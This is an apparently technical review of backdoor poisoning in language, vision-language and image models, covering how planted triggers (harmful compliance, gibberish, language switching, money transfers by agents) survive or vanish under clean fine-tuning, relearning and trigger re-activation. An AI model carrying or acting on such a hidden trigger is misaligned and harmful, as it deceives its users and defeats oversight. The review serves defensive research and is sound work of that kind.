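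The loss on clean data can fall almost to zero for an image classifier, but not for a language model, because text is never that predictable. Suppose a phrase continues with one of two words, equally often. The best possible model gives each word a probability of 50% and has a loss of 0.69 every time. Each example still pushes up the score of the word that appeared, and these pushes cancel only on average. Training on clean text therefore keeps moving the weights a little even when the model has nothing left to learn. This might slowly weaken a backdoor, though nobody appears to have tested the idea.

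Attackers can also poison the training data at more stages. Developers first pretrain a language model to predict web text, then fine-tune it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Users may fine-tune it again for a particular task. Any clean training after the poisoned stage acts as a repair, even if nobody intended it to.

### Small updates with LoRA

The team that repeated *Sleeper Agents* on Llama models mostly used LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. For each fixed weight matrix W, LoRA trains two thin matrices and adds their product:

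W′ = W + s · BA

If W is a d × d matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × d, where the rank r is much smaller than d. The scaling factor is s. With d = 4,096 and r = 8, LoRA trains 65,536 parameters per matrix instead of 16.8 million.

Earlier studies had found that LoRA removes backdoors less well than fine-tuning all the weights, and most of them attributed this to its low rank. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, disagree with that explanation, and a simple case supports them. Suppose the trigger adds a direction t to a layer's input, and the backdoor makes the layer add a vector a to its output. The part of the layer's weight matrix W that does this is atᵀ, which has rank 1. A rank-1 LoRA update could therefore cancel it exactly, but clean data don't reveal a or t.

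Luong and Chen therefore study another route, in which the update favours the correct answer so strongly that it outweighs the backdoor. For a linear classifier, they derive the scaling factor above which this happens:

s* = [ρ_bd / (ρ_cl − ρ_tr)] · (σ_pre / σ_Δ)

σ_pre and σ_Δ are the largest singular values of the poisoned weights and of the update BA, which are the most that each can amplify an input. ρ_bd measures how strongly the poisoned weights favour the attacker's label on a triggered input, ρ_cl measures how strongly the update favours the correct label, and ρ_tr measures how much the trigger can interfere with the update.

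In the derivation, the correct label's lead over the attacker's label is the sum of two contributions. Apart from a common factor, the poisoned weights contribute −ρ_bd · σ_pre and the update contributes at least s(ρ_cl − ρ_tr) · σ_Δ, so the lead is positive once s exceeds s*. For example, if σ_pre is 20 times σ_Δ, ρ_bd is 0.3, ρ_cl is 0.4 and ρ_tr is 0.1, then s* is 20.

The formal statement assumes only that the backdoor's strength is at least ρ_bd. A stronger backdoor would need a larger s, so the formula is right only if the strength is exactly ρ_bd.

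Luong and Chen found that LoRA updates to BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, had much smaller singular values than the pretrained weights across the layers. They suggest that LoRA learns little because the poisoned model can already do the task. A BERT model poisoned on one set of reviews scored 86% on another set before any fine-tuning. Their explanation is similar to the one Zhu and colleagues gave for image classifiers, but it doesn't fit every model. A Llama model in the same comparison still had much to learn, since it scored 51% on a two-way sentiment task, about what guessing would achieve.

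Luong and Chen's variant, RoRA, strengthens the update and steers it away from the main directions of the poisoned weights. They report that it substantially lowers the attack success rate while maintaining clean accuracy.

### Backdoors planted during pretraining

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025), Zhang, Rando and colleagues poisoned language models from the start of their training. They used the open OLMo architecture in five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which the attacker had written.

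The team then turned the models into chatbots by training them first to imitate examples of helpful and safe answers, then with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. The table shows which planted behaviours were still measurable afterwards.

| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger? | After instruction and preference tuning |
|---|---|---|
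| Writing gibberish | yes | survived, on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeating the user's prompt | yes | survived, and leaked more than a hand-written attack in all but the smallest model |
| Complying with harmful requests | yes | no consistent increase in unsafe answers |
| Favouring a chosen product or a false fact | no | survived as a consistent bias |

The last behaviour isn't a backdoor in the sense used here, because it affects everyone who asks about the topic.

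Zhang and colleagues call a behaviour persistent if they can still measure a difference between the poisoned model and an unpoisoned one after this training. They had no success rates for most of the attacks before the training, because the attacks target conversations and a pretrained model isn't yet a chatbot. The study therefore shows which behaviours remained, but not how much clean training weakened them.

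It is unclear why the harmful-request backdoor did not survive clean training. The safety data paired safe answers with harmful requests from the same collection the attacker had used, so clean training contradicted the backdoor almost directly. But the prompt-repeating backdoor survived, even though its questions also came from the same source as the clean instruction data.

The models may never have learned the harmful response properly. With the trigger present, they often produced broken, repetitive text instead of a harmful answer. The trigger evidently still had an effect, but a safety classifier would not count this text as harmful. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to write a coherent harmful answer because they were trained on only about 5% of the full OLMo data.

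The gibberish backdoor was much easier to learn. It survived at every model size even when the attacker wrote only 0.001% of the pretraining data, about a million tokens.

### Continued training on clean text

The number of poisoned documents may be a better measure of this kind of poisoning than their percentage of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a gibberish backdoor, while 100 were too few. In the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Mixing in more clean data made little difference.

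Training on clean data after the poisoning weakened a backdoor, but slowly. Souly and colleagues took the open model Pythia-6.9B from halfway through its pretraining and planted a backdoor that made it switch from English to German after three Latin-looking words. They varied both the share of poisoned examples in a batch and how often a poisoned batch appeared. Once the attack success rate was close to 100%, they continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens (1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step).

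The ASR declined under all three mixtures that Souly and colleagues followed, but at different rates, even though the backdoors had seemed equally strong at the start. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. With only three cases, they draw no conclusion about which kind of mixture produces the longest-lasting backdoor.

For example, suppose the ASR is 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), where m is the German response's lead over the English one. Backdoor A's lead starts at 5 and falls by 2 every 1,000 steps, while backdoor B's starts at 10 and falls by 4.

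| Clean steps | ASR of A | ASR of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | almost 100% |
| 2,000 | 73% | 88% |
| 3,000 | 27% | 12% |

The ASR can't exceed 100%, so it can't show the difference in starting strength. It also doesn't show how fast each lead will shrink. In both image classifiers and language models, two attacks with the same initial ASR may therefore not be equal tests of a repair.

In another experiment, Souly and colleagues trained Pythia on five fully poisoned batches near the very end of its pretraining, then on clean text for the remaining 995 steps. The ASR fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, meaning that each tenfold increase in steps removed about the same number of percentage points. The convex theory described earlier predicts a much faster decline. The learning rate was at its lowest, which probably slowed the decline but doesn't by itself explain its shape.

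Training on clean text also made the backdoor more precise. Just after the poisoning, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes activated the backdoor. These false activations soon almost disappeared, while the real trigger lost its effect only slowly. Hubinger and colleagues had seen adversarial training narrow a trigger in a similar way, but here ordinary pretraining did it, with no examples chosen for the purpose. A defender who searches for a backdoor by trying likely phrases would therefore be more likely to find it before the clean training than after.

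### Clean instructions and targeted examples

Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor during instruction tuning. It made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger. When all the poisoned examples came first, further fine-tuning on 100,000 harmless instructions brought the ASR close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. (At the stated batch size of 32, this takes about 3,100 steps. The paper prints 32,000, which is probably a slip.)

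The later data contained no harmful requests and no refusals, so nothing in them directly contradicted the backdoor. This supports the view that enough clean training makes a model forget. However, the fine-tuning data also damaged the model. Fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples without poison lowered its score on a set of easy science questions from 95% to 50%, partly because its answer format changed and it often failed to reply with a letter. The model may still have forgotten the backdoor as part of a more general loss.

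Examples aimed at the attacker's response worked much faster. To imitate safety training, Souly and colleagues treated German as the bad behaviour and trained models to answer German questions in English, using examples without the trigger. In Pythia, 2,000 such examples brought the attack success rate (ASR) almost to zero in 250 steps, whether or not the model had first trained on 52,000 ordinary instructions. In GPT-3.5-turbo, which they could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service, about 100 examples reduced the ASR to below 30%.

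A defender can do this only with some idea of what the backdoor makes the model do. Developers often have that idea when the backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests, since safety training already aims to make models refuse them. They are unlikely to include examples that train the model not to switch to German or repeat a particular phrase. Souly and colleagues say they haven't assessed whether their backdoors would survive realistic safety training, so the near-zero result doesn't answer that question.

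### Clean data from the attacked task

Defenders are in the best position when they have clean examples of the task that the attacker poisoned. Cui and colleagues tested this case on three small language models. They planted backdoors in a sentiment classification task, using a fixed string of rare tokens as the trigger and "sorry, I cannot answer that" as the response, and then fine-tuned the models on clean examples of the same task.

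| Model | Trigger length | ASR before | ASR after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 3 tokens | 100% | 70% | 90.7% | 91.1% |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | 15 tokens | 87% | 4% | 91.7% | 94.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10 tokens | 46% | 0% | 95.0% | 95.1% |

Clean fine-tuning almost removed two of the three backdoors without reducing accuracy on the task. The backdoor whose success rate fell to 0% had worked on fewer than half of the triggered inputs before fine-tuning, which makes that result less impressive. Triggers optimised for persistence survived fine-tuning better than these ordinary ones.

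The backdoor in the smallest model lasted longest, which is the opposite of what *Sleeper Agents* found. But the smallest model also had the shortest trigger and the strongest backdoor before the repair. Any of these three differences could explain the result.

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about images or describes them. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, studied two such models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. In both, a small module called the adapter passes features from an image encoder to a language model. The attacker and the defender each trained only the adapter.

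The attacker used 3,000 examples, of which 10% to 30% were poisoned. Images containing the trigger made the model write "you have been hacked lol", either instead of its normal answer or within it. The defender then fine-tuned the model for two passes over 1,000 clean examples at a learning rate of 0.0002.

The table shows each figure before and after clean fine-tuning. CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches human-written captions and can exceed 100, while the V-score measures how accurately the model answers questions. TrojVLM and VLOOD, two attacks designed for vision-language models, make the model insert the phrase into an otherwise normal answer.

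| Attack | LLaVA captions: ASR (%) | CIDEr | Qwen captions: ASR (%) | CIDEr | Qwen questions: ASR (%) | V-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.4 → 98.4 | 121 → 135 | 99.8 → 59.0 | 71 → 71 | 100 → 7.2 | 84 → 58 |
| Blended | 97.9 → 93.2 | 130 → 137 | 95.7 → 19.3 | 68 → 50 | 97.5 → 0.2 | 84 → 9 |
| WaNet | 98.6 → 96.3 | 121 → 130 | 99.8 → 4.9 | 68 → 68 | 96.8 → 0 | 85 → 37 |
| SSBA | 98.4 → 83.6 | 127 → 136 | 99.4 → 36.9 | 66 → 57 | 99.8 → 0 | 83 → 65 |
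| TrojVLM | 100 → 96.1 | 108 → 128 | 100 → 96.1 | 79 → 63 | 100 → 0 | 84 → 37 |
| VLOOD | 81.6 → 28.3 | 117 → 128 | 99.8 → 91.0 | 25 → 70 | 100 → 94.0 | 85 → 86 |

On LLaVA captions, clean fine-tuning left the attack success rate above 83% for five of the six attacks. On questions, every attack still succeeded at least 87% of the time.

These results suggest that backdoors can survive clean fine-tuning even when the model doesn't already fit the clean data. Captions improved for every LLaVA model, so the models were still learning from that data. The VLOOD attack on Qwen is an even clearer example. The attack had badly damaged the model's captions, and clean fine-tuning raised their score from 25 to 70, but the backdoor still worked on 91% of triggered images.

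On questions, clean fine-tuning of Qwen lowered the ASR much further, but five of the six models also lost accuracy. For Blended, the ASR fell to 0.20% and the V-score fell from 83.56 to 8.66. Four other backdoors also almost disappeared, with V-score losses of 18 to 48 points. The sixth model kept its accuracy and its backdoor. Since the ASR counts only outputs that contain the attacker's phrase, a model that can no longer answer properly may have an ASR close to zero even if fine-tuning did not selectively remove the backdoor. A matched control would show how much of the damage comes from the fine-tuning itself.

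In at least one case, clean fine-tuning removed a backdoor with no loss of quality, cutting WaNet's attack success rate on Qwen captions from 99.8% to 4.9%. On LLaVA, the rate was still 96.3% after fine-tuning with the same amount of clean data and the same learning rate. Krčo and colleagues found a similar gap between two speech models.

Yang and colleagues attribute these failures to a few directions in the adapter's weights that the backdoor has taken over. Their own method, OrthoPurify, uses clean data to find those directions instead of fine-tuning the backdoored model:

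1. Take the original adapter from before the suspect fine-tuning, and train it for eight steps on 64 clean examples.
2. Compare the main directions of this weight update with those of the suspect model's update.
3. Remove from the suspect update any direction that differs from the clean ones by more than 50°.

The attack success rate was 0% in all 24 combinations of model, task and attack, and the models mostly kept their ordinary performance. The method requires the original weights, which are public for these models. An attacker who knows about the method can bring the directions closer together, and the defender then has to lower the threshold.

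According to the paper, clean fine-tuning and the three other baseline defences left at least 93% of the suspect update's energy (its squared size) along the hijacked directions. One of those defences, *Fine-Pruning*, still cut the attack success rate of BadNets on LLaVA captions to 0.59%, so a backdoor can apparently stop working while most of this energy remains. The remaining energy therefore doesn't fully explain why backdoors survive.

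### Comparing the studies

The table sets the main results side by side.

| Study | When the poison came | Triggered response | Parameters | Later clean training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | pretraining | gibberish | 0.6 to 7 billion | instructions and preferences | survived |
| Zhang and colleagues | pretraining | harmful answer | 0.6 to 7 billion | instructions and preferences | not measurable |
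| Souly and colleagues | resumed pretraining | switch to German | 6.9 billion | web text | slow decline |
| Souly and colleagues | resumed pretraining | switch to German | 6.9 billion | German questions answered in English | near zero |
| Souly and colleagues | instruction tuning | harmful answer | 8 billion | harmless instructions | near zero |
| Cui and colleagues | task tuning | fixed refusal | 0.5 to 1.5 billion | same task, all weights | 0% to 70% |
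| Yang and colleagues | task tuning | fixed phrase | 7 and 8 billion | same task, adapter only | 0% to 99% |

No study compares the same backdoor planted at two training stages and followed by the same clean training, so the effect of the stage is unknown. Planting a backdoor during pretraining doesn't guarantee that it lasts, since the harmful-answer backdoor disappeared while the gibberish one survived. Both were planted at the same stage, in models of the same sizes and at the same poisoning rate, so the most likely causes of the difference are the response each one triggers and how the clean data relates to that response.

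How thoroughly the attacker trains the backdoor may matter more than the training stage at which it is inserted. Souly and colleagues removed their backdoor from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by fine-tuning the model on harmless instructions at a learning rate of 0.00005. In the replication of *Sleeper Agents*, a Llama model of the same size kept its backdoor at that learning rate, but its backdoor training had been far longer. Souly and colleagues needed only about 100 poisoned examples for a fully working backdoor. The backdoor responses and the clean data also differed between the two experiments, so the comparison is only suggestive.

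The effect of model size is hard to separate from other factors, even within a single study. Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, or about 166 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 14 for the largest. They found no clear effect of size, except that larger models were more prone to repeat their prompts. Souly and colleagues used more training data for larger models, but their main experiments measured how easily a backdoor can be implanted, not how long it lasts.

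All the language-model triggers were fixed strings, so these experiments can't show whether clean training works better against a trigger that depends on meaning, such as a topic or a date. The image triggers varied more, but which ones survived depended on the model. VLOOD was the weakest of the six after clean fine-tuning on LLaVA captions and one of the two strongest on Qwen captions.

These studies don't show how much the update method matters, because they also differ in many other ways. LoRA often fails, but perhaps not because it leaves the poisoned weights in place. Souly and colleagues brought Pythia's ASR almost to zero after instruction tuning with LoRA, and they appear to have used LoRA for the targeted examples too. On LLaVA, the backdoor survived even though the defender retrained exactly the weights that held it. To isolate the effect of the update method, an experimenter would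 have to apply LoRA and full fine-tuning to the same poisoned model, with the same clean examples, and tune the learning rate separately for each, because a rate that suits one can be far too low or too high for the other.

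## Whether the backdoor is erased or suppressed

A repaired model that ignores its trigger may have lost the backdoor, or it may have kept most of it in a form that a little more training restores. Three standards of removal help to tell these cases apart:

- The ASR standard: the original trigger works no more often than it would on a model that never had the backdoor.
- The relearning standard: the repaired model relearns the backdoor no faster than such a model learns it for the first time.
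- The trace standard: nothing inside the model still connects the trigger to the attacker's response.

Most papers on purification report only the attack success rate (ASR). A repair that meets the ASR standard but fails the relearning standard has suppressed the backdoor without erasing it.

### How a low ASR can hide a fast return

The ASR and relearning standards can give different results, as a small example shows. Suppose one weight, a, sets how strongly a model detects the trigger, and another, b, sets how strongly that detection drives the attacker's response. The backdoor's strength is a·b, and training on triggered examples lowers the loss ½(1 − ab)².

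A repair cuts b to 0 but leaves the detector weight a at 1, so the backdoor's strength, ab, is 0. A model that never had the backdoor starts with both weights at 0.1, for a strength of 0.01. An attacker then trains both models on triggered examples at a learning rate of 0.1. The repaired model passes a strength of 0.5 after six steps, and the other model after 24. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so the surviving detector lets the repaired model relearn quickly, even though its backdoor started out weaker.

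### Replanting the same backdoor

Sha and colleagues tested how quickly a model relearns a backdoor after super-fine-tuning, their defence that uses a cyclical learning rate. They assumed a powerful attacker who can retrain the repaired model and repeats the original attack exactly. With BadNets on CIFAR-10 and a poisoning rate of 10%, the attack success rate rose from 7.3% to 93.5% within two passes through the data. A clean model needed seven passes to reach a similar level.

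At a poisoning rate of 1%, the clean model took 15 passes to reach an attack success rate (ASR) of 81.9%, while the repaired models exceeded that in three to six. Some repaired models were more vulnerable than the super-fine-tuned ones. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, three passes brought the ASR to 2.3% after super-fine-tuning, but to 76.3% after ABL, a defence that isolates suspected poisoned examples and trains the model against them.

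The paper concludes that super-fine-tuning has no strong effect on re-injection, which is hard to reconcile with re-injection taking two passes when backdooring a clean model took seven. But the experiment lacks a matched control, which would be a clean model super-fine-tuned before the backdoor is planted. Without one, we can't tell whether super-fine-tuning makes any model learn new things faster. Faster re-injection also does limited practical harm at the highest poisoning rate, because an attacker who controls a tenth of the training data can backdoor a clean model with five more passes.

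### Relearning from a handful of images

The relearning standard matters more when the attacker can slip in only a few examples. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested this case in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. The defences they tested included feature shift tuning (FST), which their own group had proposed.

The researchers retrained each repaired CIFAR-10 model for five passes over 1,000 images, one to ten of them poisoned. They did the same to a model that had never had a backdoor and to models repaired by "exact purification". In exact purification, the defender knows the real trigger, adds it to a tenth of the clean images, keeps their correct labels and fine-tunes on the result.

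The table shows the ASR, in per cent, before and after this retraining. The original attacks had poisoned 5% of the data. BTI-DBF reconstructs the trigger and trains the model to ignore it. The same paper proposes PAM, a new defence.

| Model | BadNets (5 poisoned images) | Blended (1) | SSBA (10) | LC (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.6 → 0.2 | 0.9 → 8.1 | 0.6 → 1.3 | 0.8 → 1.3 |
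| Exact purification | 0.9 → 1.1 | 3.4 → 4.9 | 0.5 → 2.5 | 0.5 → 0.4 |
| ANP | 4.2 → 100 | 0.3 → 54.9 | 0.4 → 82.7 | 0.9 → 97.9 |
| I-BAU | 1.6 → 100 | 5.8 → 100 | 1.6 → 94.0 | 2.5 → 99.3 |
| FT-SAM | 2.1 → 100 | 2.0 → 78.9 | 4.8 → 72.2 | 3.1 → 97.9 |
| FST | 0.8 → 100 | 0.8 → 99.9 | 0.6 → 85.5 | 0.4 → 90.4 |
| BTI-DBF | 1.1 → 100 | 0.0 → 99.8 | 2.5 → 68.6 | 2.6 → 100 |
| PAM | 1.1 → 3.9 | 1.7 → 2.7 | 1.2 → 3.3 | 4.9 → 8.3 |

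Before the retraining, these models have nearly the same ASR. Afterwards, nearly all of the five existing defences have lost their effect, while the clean model has barely changed. FT-SAM and FST are the closest of these defences to vanilla fine-tuning, since they use only clean data, and both suppressed the backdoors without erasing them. Min and colleagues didn't test vanilla fine-tuning itself.

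Exact purification can meet the relearning standard, but that doesn't prove the backdoor is erased. It trains the model on triggered inputs with correct labels, so the model may have learned to ignore the trigger, which is different from never having learned to respond to it.

The result depends heavily on the number of poisoned images. The researchers used only five BadNets images because ten would have significantly raised the clean model's ASR too, so its ASR of 0.2% doesn't mean it was far from learning the backdoor. A fuller test would gradually increase the number of poisoned images and report how many each model needs to reach an ASR of 50%. It would also give a clean model the same repair before retraining it, for the same reason as with super-fine-tuning.

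The backdoor didn't always return fully. On ResNet-50, a larger network, the same five BadNets images brought the ASR back to only 17.9% after I-BAU, compared with 4.1% for the clean model.

Min and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each repair moves the model from the backdoored one. They mixed the weights of each repaired model with those of the original backdoored model in varying proportions. With most repairs, the ASR rose above 20% by the time the two models contributed about equally. With exact purification, it stayed low until more than 80% of the mixture came from the backdoored model. The existing repairs apparently left the model just outside the region where the backdoor works, which fits Wei and colleagues' finding that vanilla fine-tuning stops too early as it moves away from the backdoored model.

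Path-aware minimisation (PAM) is meant to move the model further from the backdoored weights. At each step, it computes the gradient at a point between the current and backdoored weights, where the backdoor is stronger, and uses that gradient to update the current weights. On CIFAR-10, PAM lowered average clean accuracy from 94.6% to 92.7%. On Tiny ImageNet, the average ASR rose from 1.6% to 7.5% after retraining, although the paper claims an average below 4.5% on every dataset.

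PAM trains on triggers reconstructed by BTI-DBF, so it needs more than clean images. The researchers used a larger step for BadNets and LC than for Blended and SSBA, but a real defender wouldn't know which attack they faced. However, the researchers report that results vary little once the step is large enough.

*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* proposes that, in general, removing a backdoor completely requires training on a task that overlaps with the backdoor task and is orthogonal to the ordinary one, so that the model forgets the backdoor task but retains the ordinary one. If that is right, clean data alone are poorly suited to erasing a backdoor, because training on them is the ordinary task.

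### Changing the trigger instead of the model

An attacker may not need to retrain anything. The ASR standard covers only the original trigger, and a slightly different one may still work.

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, searched for a small change to the original trigger that would make it work again on repaired models. They considered attackers who have the model's weights, attackers who can only query the model, and attackers who apply likely defences to their own copy of the backdoored model, then use the modified trigger they find on the target model. They report that the dormant backdoors were easy to reactivate.

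Min and colleagues trained a small network to add a faint pattern to triggered images, so that the repaired model would respond to them as its retrained version does. This raised the attack success rate by 66 percentage points on average. However, building the pattern requires a retrained copy of a repaired model, and patterns built against one defence had an average success rate of only 32.1% against the others.

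Any such search can find a pattern that works without a backdoor, because clean neural networks also misclassify images altered with a carefully chosen pattern, known as adversarial examples. Patterns from the first version of the method just described fooled clean models too, so the researchers added a penalty for patterns that also fooled a model repaired by exact purification. With the penalty, the patterns had little effect on clean models or on images without the trigger.

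Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, went further and searched for triggers that look nothing like the original. They first computed a backdoor direction, d, by subtracting the model's average features for clean images from its average features for triggered ones. They then adjusted each clean image x, within a limit on the change to any pixel, to increase:

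−L(f(x), target label) + β⟨φ(x), d⟩

The first term rewards the attacker's label, the second rewards features φ(x) that point along the backdoor direction, and β sets the balance between them. Even where a defence had cut the original trigger's ASR to chance, the new triggers succeeded more than 90% of the time.

It is less clear that the attacks used the backdoor, because an ordinary adversarial search, without the second term, succeeded about as often. Abad and colleagues answer that both searches can lead to the same direction in feature space. But they define the backdoor region as all the features that the classifier assigns to the target label, and a model without a backdoor has such a region too. The 90% success rate is evidence against a repair only if the same search succeeds clearly less often on a model that never had a backdoor.

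### Recognition without execution

For the trace standard, Zhu and colleagues propose a backdoor existence coefficient. They pick out the neurons that respond most to the trigger in the backdoored model, then measure how similar the neurons' activity on triggered images is in the repaired model. For each layer they compute:

(S_repaired − S_clean) / (S_backdoored − S_clean)

Each S is a model's similarity to the backdoored model, so S_backdoored compares that model with itself and equals 1. If S_clean is 0.4 and S_repaired is 0.85, the layer scores 0.75. The coefficient is the average of the layer scores and ranges from 0 for the clean model to 1 for the backdoored one. It stayed high in repaired models whose ASR was close to zero.

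Part of that similarity may have nothing to do with the backdoor. A repaired model starts from the backdoored model's weights, while the clean model is trained separately, so the repaired model should resemble the backdoored one more even if fine-tuning erased the backdoor. Computing the same coefficient for neurons that don't respond to the trigger would show how much of the similarity comes from the shared starting weights.

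Huang and colleagues used behaviour to measure whether agents recognised the trigger. Their backdoored agents wrote a fixed phrase, such as "Trigger subnet detected!", before carrying out the harmful action, so the researchers could count the phrase and the action separately. The defence planted a second, known backdoor and then trained it away, which differs from fine-tuning on clean data alone.

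In 19 of the 100 experiments where the second backdoor was successfully planted, the model still recognised the original trigger but no longer carried out the original action. This remaining recognition can be dangerous because it can activate a different action. In eight of the 19, the original trigger set off the second backdoor's action at least half the time.

After the removal step, harmful actions mostly stopped. The researchers had trained three of the models to acknowledge the second trigger and refuse, and these models still recognized it 100% of the time while its attack success rate fell to zero. This shows that a model can recognize a trigger without acting on it, though these models were trained to do exactly that.

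The evidence from inside the network comes from the single repaired model described earlier, in which words connected with the backdoor stayed prominent at some intermediate layers. The researchers calibrated their method on 64 to 160 examples from the backdoor and repair data, whereas the original method used about 1,000 ordinary texts. Calibrating on this data could make words about the trigger appear more prominent than they are.

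A model that never had a backdoor can also recognize a trigger. One of the triggers in this study was a request written in French, and any capable language model recognizes French. In the example with weights a and b, weight a would start near 1 in such a model even without a backdoor. The trace standard therefore makes sense only as a comparison with a clean model, and it should concern the link from trigger to response.

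### When a low ASR is enough

A defender can reasonably reply that a dormant backdoor does no harm. If nobody will train the model on poisoned data again, it doesn't matter how fast the model could relearn the backdoor, and attack success rate (ASR) may be the only standard the defender needs.

This holds best for a model whose weights stay fixed after the repair, such as a traffic-sign classifier that a manufacturer permanently installs in a car. The attacker must also be unable to adapt the trigger, which is harder to do with a sticker on a sign than with the pixels of an uploaded image, because the sticker is harder to adjust precisely. However, an attacker who supplied the backdoored model still has the original weights, and can test likely defences on them to look for a variant of the trigger that still works afterwards.

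The reply fails once other people fine-tune the model on data they haven't checked. One to ten poisoned images in 1,000 were enough to restore most of the backdoors in the table above, and the same images would have had little effect on a clean model. Someone who collects training examples from users or the web could easily let in that many. Even clean data may be unsafe if later training undoes whatever suppressed the backdoor, as when the Llama models that had learned to talk like pirates went back to normal speech. A developer who releases a repaired model for others to adapt should therefore hold it to the relearning standard.

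### Tests for a purification claim

Evidence that a repair stops an attack should include the attack success rate (ASR) during the repair and after further clean training, and a search for altered triggers. Evidence that the repair erases the backdoor should also include a relearning test at several doses of poisoned data. Internal traces are useful supporting evidence, but nobody has established what score a safe model should get. Every test should compare the repaired model with a clean model that has been through the same repair.

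| Test | Needs the attacker's trigger? | Also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | no | clean images kept out of the repair |
| ASR during and after the repair | yes | the target response |
| ASR after further clean training | yes | more clean data |
| ASR of altered triggers | yes, as a starting point or to find the backdoor direction | the weights, many queries or a similar model |
| Relearning from a few poisoned examples | yes | the attacker's label or response |
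| Backdoor existence coefficient | yes | the model from before the repair |

Since a real defender can run only the first of these tests, they have to assume that the unknown backdoor behaves like those in researchers' experiments.

Defenders may be able to get around this by planting a decoy, a backdoor whose trigger they chose. If the decoy still works after the repair, the repair was probably too weak. Removing the decoy is much weaker evidence that the original backdoor is gone, since the original survived the decoy's removal in *Backdoor in the Loop*. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* reports more encouraging results. Removing one backdoor also weakened others, and the effect grew with the share of the removal data that contained the known trigger.

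Even when the defender knows one of the attacker's triggers, training away that backdoor can still leave others working. Huang and colleagues planted two to four backdoors together and trained away one at a time. This brought the attack success rate of the others below 5% in 52 of 60 cases. In one of the remaining eight, they removed a backdoor triggered by an internet address, but a second backdoor, triggered by French, still made the model transfer money every time.
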